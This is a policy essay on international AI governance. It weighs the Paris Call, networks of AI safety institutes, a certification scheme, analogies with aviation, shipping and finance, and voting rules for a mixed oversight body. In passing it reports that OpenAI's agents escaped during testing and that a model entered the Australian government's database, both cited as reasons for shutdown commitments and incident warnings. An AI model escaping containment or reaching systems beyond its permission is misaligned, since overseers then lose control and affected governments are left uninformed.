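The published terms include no commitments to other countries. Australians learned only in September that OpenAI's model had entered their government's database in June, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have changed that. An agreement on nuclear accidents is a better model for countries in Australia's position. The Soviet Union did not promptly tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. By that September, states had negotiated a convention at the IAEA that requires a government to notify any country its accident may affect. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it took effect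 in October. An AI version could be open to every state and still be set up quickly, because governments would only have to share a warning.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at first, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI.

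The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The signers promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish test results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most useful commitment, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Governments also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

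Much of the rest is hedged. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers recognised the value of sharing information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The published versions also differ slightly. The French and Dutch governments' versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian one does not.

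The declaration came less than seven weeks after the Security Council meeting it mentions, which is fast for a text that covers so much. But none of the governments that signed it has primary legal authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies are American. The signers could still require tests for any model sold in their own countries. This would give them some power over commercial products, but not over a model that a company used only internally in the United States.

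### Should the countries with frontier AI start alone?

The case for starting with a small group is strong. The UN Scientific Panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They also have the legal power to make most frontier developers comply. A deal between them could reduce the risk for everyone years before 193 governments finished a treaty.

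In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues suggested pursuing a small-group agreement and a universal treaty at the same time. They thought a small group might be necessary to get any agreement soon, and could also help the wider talks. A government that can stop a universal treaty has less bargaining power if others can go ahead without it.

The drawback is that countries joining later may have to accept rules they had no part in writing. China, for example, negotiated for 15 years before joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, on terms stricter than the founders had accepted. Saint Kitts and Nevis would have much less to bargain with than China, which could offer access to an enormous market.

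An AI group could reduce this problem by putting an expiry date on its founding rules. For example, the rules could lapse after three years unless a majority of the enlarged membership renewed them. The founders would get an early start, and later members could reopen the thresholds, exemptions and voting rules. But the founders might refuse to include this clause, and a lapse could leave no rules in place if the members failed to agree on new ones.

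Even a small group needs the support of its most powerful potential member. Stan reports that the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI, although the group has far fewer members than the UN and the United States held the G20 presidency at the time.

### A network without a central overseer

National AI safety and security institutes already cooperate without a world authority. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run joint tests of models in several languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. These can find faults that tests in English would miss. The Paris Call's signers want the network to make test results easier to compare and to share them with more countries.

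In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues for building on these institutes. The article responds to the Finnish and Norwegian call for controls on frontier AI, which leaders from more than 30 countries had signed by October. Komaitis considers the call's demands for testing essential but has doubts about a new central institution. Governments already depend on AI companies for much of the evidence needed to regulate them, and an overseer far from where people use AI would not give each country its own expertise.

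Komaitis draws on the history of the internet, where separate organisations write the technical standards, allocate the numbers and coordinate the names, and none of them runs the whole network. Security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted a large part of the internet, and the response was badly coordinated. Governments, companies and universities then set up their own response teams instead of creating a world security agency. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting those teams so they could warn one another.

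For AI, this would let countries take part without building frontier systems. An institute in Nairobi, for example, could find a language problem that evaluators in Silicon Valley had missed, then share its method with counterparts in New Delhi. Komaitis wants common standards for tests and reports, accreditation for institutes that handle sensitive models, secure ways to exchange information, and controlled access to the models.

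A network of institutes is a good answer to the shortage of local expertise, which a world inspectorate would not fix. The network could also grow one institute at a time, without waiting for a treaty.

The internet comparison is weaker on power, and Komaitis partly accepts this, noting that AI is much more concentrated. The internet was also less free of central control than the comparison suggests. ICANN, which coordinates its names, worked under a contract with the US government until 2016, and other governments objected for years. More importantly, a response team and the owner of an infected computer usually both want to remove the infection, whereas an institute that finds a dangerous ability may want a developer to delay a profitable model.

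If the developer or its government refused to cooperate, the network could publish a warning, share defences and stop accepting that country's test results. It could not enter a data centre or order a shutdown. The developer's government could do both, but it might be the one refusing to cooperate. In that case, other countries would have to restrict trade, impose sanctions or keep the model out of their markets. A network needs an agreement on such steps to deal with the hardest cases, although it can do a lot of useful work before one exists.

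### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed a way to supply that pressure through trade. Their International AI Organization would check whether countries regulated civilian AI properly, while national regulators dealt with the companies:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards and create the organisation.
2. Each state puts the standards into law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
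3. The organisation examines the state's laws and regulator, and decides whether to certify the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those states.
5. After a transition period, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

Governments often hesitate to sanction a trading partner because they hope others will bear the cost. The last step is meant to solve this problem by making the penalty apply automatically under national laws. A state that failed to apply it would risk its own certificate. States would have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas under the UN Charter they need a vote to start enforcing them.

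American regulators could inspect American companies without revealing the companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. For countries with few experts, the organisation could offer to monitor local companies. It could also help spread safe AI. Its board would include countries with and without frontier AI, as well as technical experts and civil society.

The import ban would be very hard to enforce now. A customs officer can inspect a shipment of chips but cannot tell whether a shoe designer used a chatbot from an uncertified country. Members would probably need to limit the ban to AI services, models and a short list of products.

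A larger problem would arise if the United States refused certification, because members would have to give up the American AI that their banks, hospitals and governments use, and few would be willing to. The same penalty could be devastating for a small country that imports all its chips. Certification would therefore put the most pressure on the countries least likely to build dangerous models, unless the United States and China accepted it first.

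### How planes, ships and banks do it

All three industries that Trager and colleagues use as models have international standards, but individual countries and businesses impose most of the penalties.

In civil aviation, ICAO audits how well governments oversee safety and publishes serious concerns, but it cannot ground an airline. In 2015 it found serious problems with Thailand's oversight, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating later that year, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new American routes. ICAO removed its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. A good audit can prompt other countries to act, but a powerful country can keep its own restrictions for years after the international body lifts its warning.

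Shipping shows what can go wrong when companies choose their regulator. A ship is subject to the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, and nearly half of the world's shipping capacity is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The International Maritime Organization audits governments, but port inspectors do much of the enforcement. They can board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, including ships from countries that never joined the relevant treaty. Certificates alone are not enough, since the tanker *Prestige* had valid ones when it broke up off Spain in 2002.

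An AI developer might similarly look for the most lenient country that could still certify it. Importing countries could guard against this by testing models before allowing their sale, as ports inspect ships, but they would miss models that companies used only internally.

The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on financial crime, based on members' reviews of one another's laws and how well they work. Banks often check transactions with listed countries more closely or avoid those countries. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being on the group's "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

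The lists work without an international police force, but the task force does not apply them equally. In 2016 it found that the United States failed its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, yet it did not put the country on the grey list. It has listed some of its other members, including South Africa and Türkiye. An AI certifier could face similar accusations of bias if it failed a small country for a weakness it tolerated in a large one. Publishing the scores and the rule for failing would make unequal treatment easier to challenge.

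### Who could pass or block a decision?

A mixed body could use different voting rules for different decisions. The table assumes that every member votes for or against.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of 193 states | 97 | 97 |
| Two-thirds of 193 states | 129 | 65 |
| Simple majority of a 35-seat board | 18 | 18 |
| Two-thirds of a 35-seat board | 24 | 12 |
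| Consensus, at any size | No objection | 1 |
| IMF's rule for its most important decisions | 85 per cent of weighted votes | Just over 15 per cent |

The 65 least populous UN members, enough to block a two-thirds decision, have only about 1 per cent of the world's people. The 54 African states would need 11 partners to block one. The G77's 134 members could pass one on their own, though they rarely all want the same thing.

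How the body counted absent members would also matter. The General Assembly appointed the UN Scientific Panel by 117 votes to two. That majority would have been too small under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 193 members, but if only votes for and against counted, 80 of the 119 would have been enough. Small delegations miss many votes, so counting absence as opposition would make it much easier to block an AI body's decisions.

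The IMF instead keeps its largest contributors involved by giving them more votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough for a veto, while China has about 6 per cent and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 per cent, just short of a veto.

Weighting votes by computing power would be even more lopsided. By the UN panel's estimate, the United States would have 75 per cent of the votes and could pass any decision that needed a two-thirds majority on its own. China, with 15 per cent, could not block a decision that needed 85 per cent. China would have little reason to join, and most other countries would have almost no influence.

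A double majority, like the Montreal Protocol's, would protect countries with and without frontier developers by requiring a majority of each group. But if only the United States and China counted as frontier countries, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto. They would lose their vetoes if a third country qualified, because two of the three could then outvote the other. Founders would need to decide in advance whether they wanted that.

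### What a mixed body would offer

In a sensible division of work, the assembly would decide the budget and the founding rules and elect most of the board. The board would set technical thresholds and decide whether a country had broken its commitments. The inspectors would decide when to open an inquiry and publish their technical conclusions without needing approval from either body, so investigating an AI accident would not require a vote of 193 countries.

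The board's makeup would determine how much protection the leading AI countries had. If 12 of 35 seats belonged to countries with large AI industries, those countries could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The United States and China would each need 11 allies to do so. Reserved seats would also guarantee both countries a place on the board, whereas elected members can lose theirs, as Russia did on ICAO's council in 2022.

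| Design | United States | China | Small state without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings from its main rival, without new limits | The same, and recognition as the other leading AI power | Nothing, unless the two pass on warnings |
| Paris Call | Shared tests, but pressure on its companies | Shared tests, in a text it did not sign | Published results and a declaration it can sign |
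| Network of institutes | Influence through skill and access to models | Shared methods, if it joins | Training and local tests, if someone pays |
| Certification | Control over inspections of its own companies, but a risk of trade limits | Access to chips, if certified | Help with monitoring, but little power to refuse |
| IMF-style weighting | Probably a veto | Less influence than the United States | A very small vote |
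| Mixed body | A reserved seat, but no veto | A reserved seat, but no veto | An equal assembly vote and an occasional board seat |

The current US administration has good reason to keep the incident channel, which gives it information and restricts nothing. The administration would probably reject the mixed body however its founders arranged the seats. A later administration might see more to gain from the body if it wanted to limit a dangerous kind of training. It would need confidence that Chinese developers were stopping too, which a jointly governed inspectorate could provide. OpenAI's earlier idea of a US-led body would be easier for Washington to accept than the mixed body, but harder for Beijing.

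China would have more reason to join a mixed body than a certification scheme run by the countries that control chips, because an assembly would give China's many partners a vote. It would find accepting inspectors harder. It would also want a promise that a certificate or a clean inspection would lead to better access to technology, the concession American officials would least like to make.

The mixed body offers a small state the most and costs it very little. If it used the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, the smallest share of a 400-million-euro budget would be 4,000 euros a year. Freeing a diplomat to attend the meetings would cost far more, so the founders should let small states share a delegate and vote remotely.
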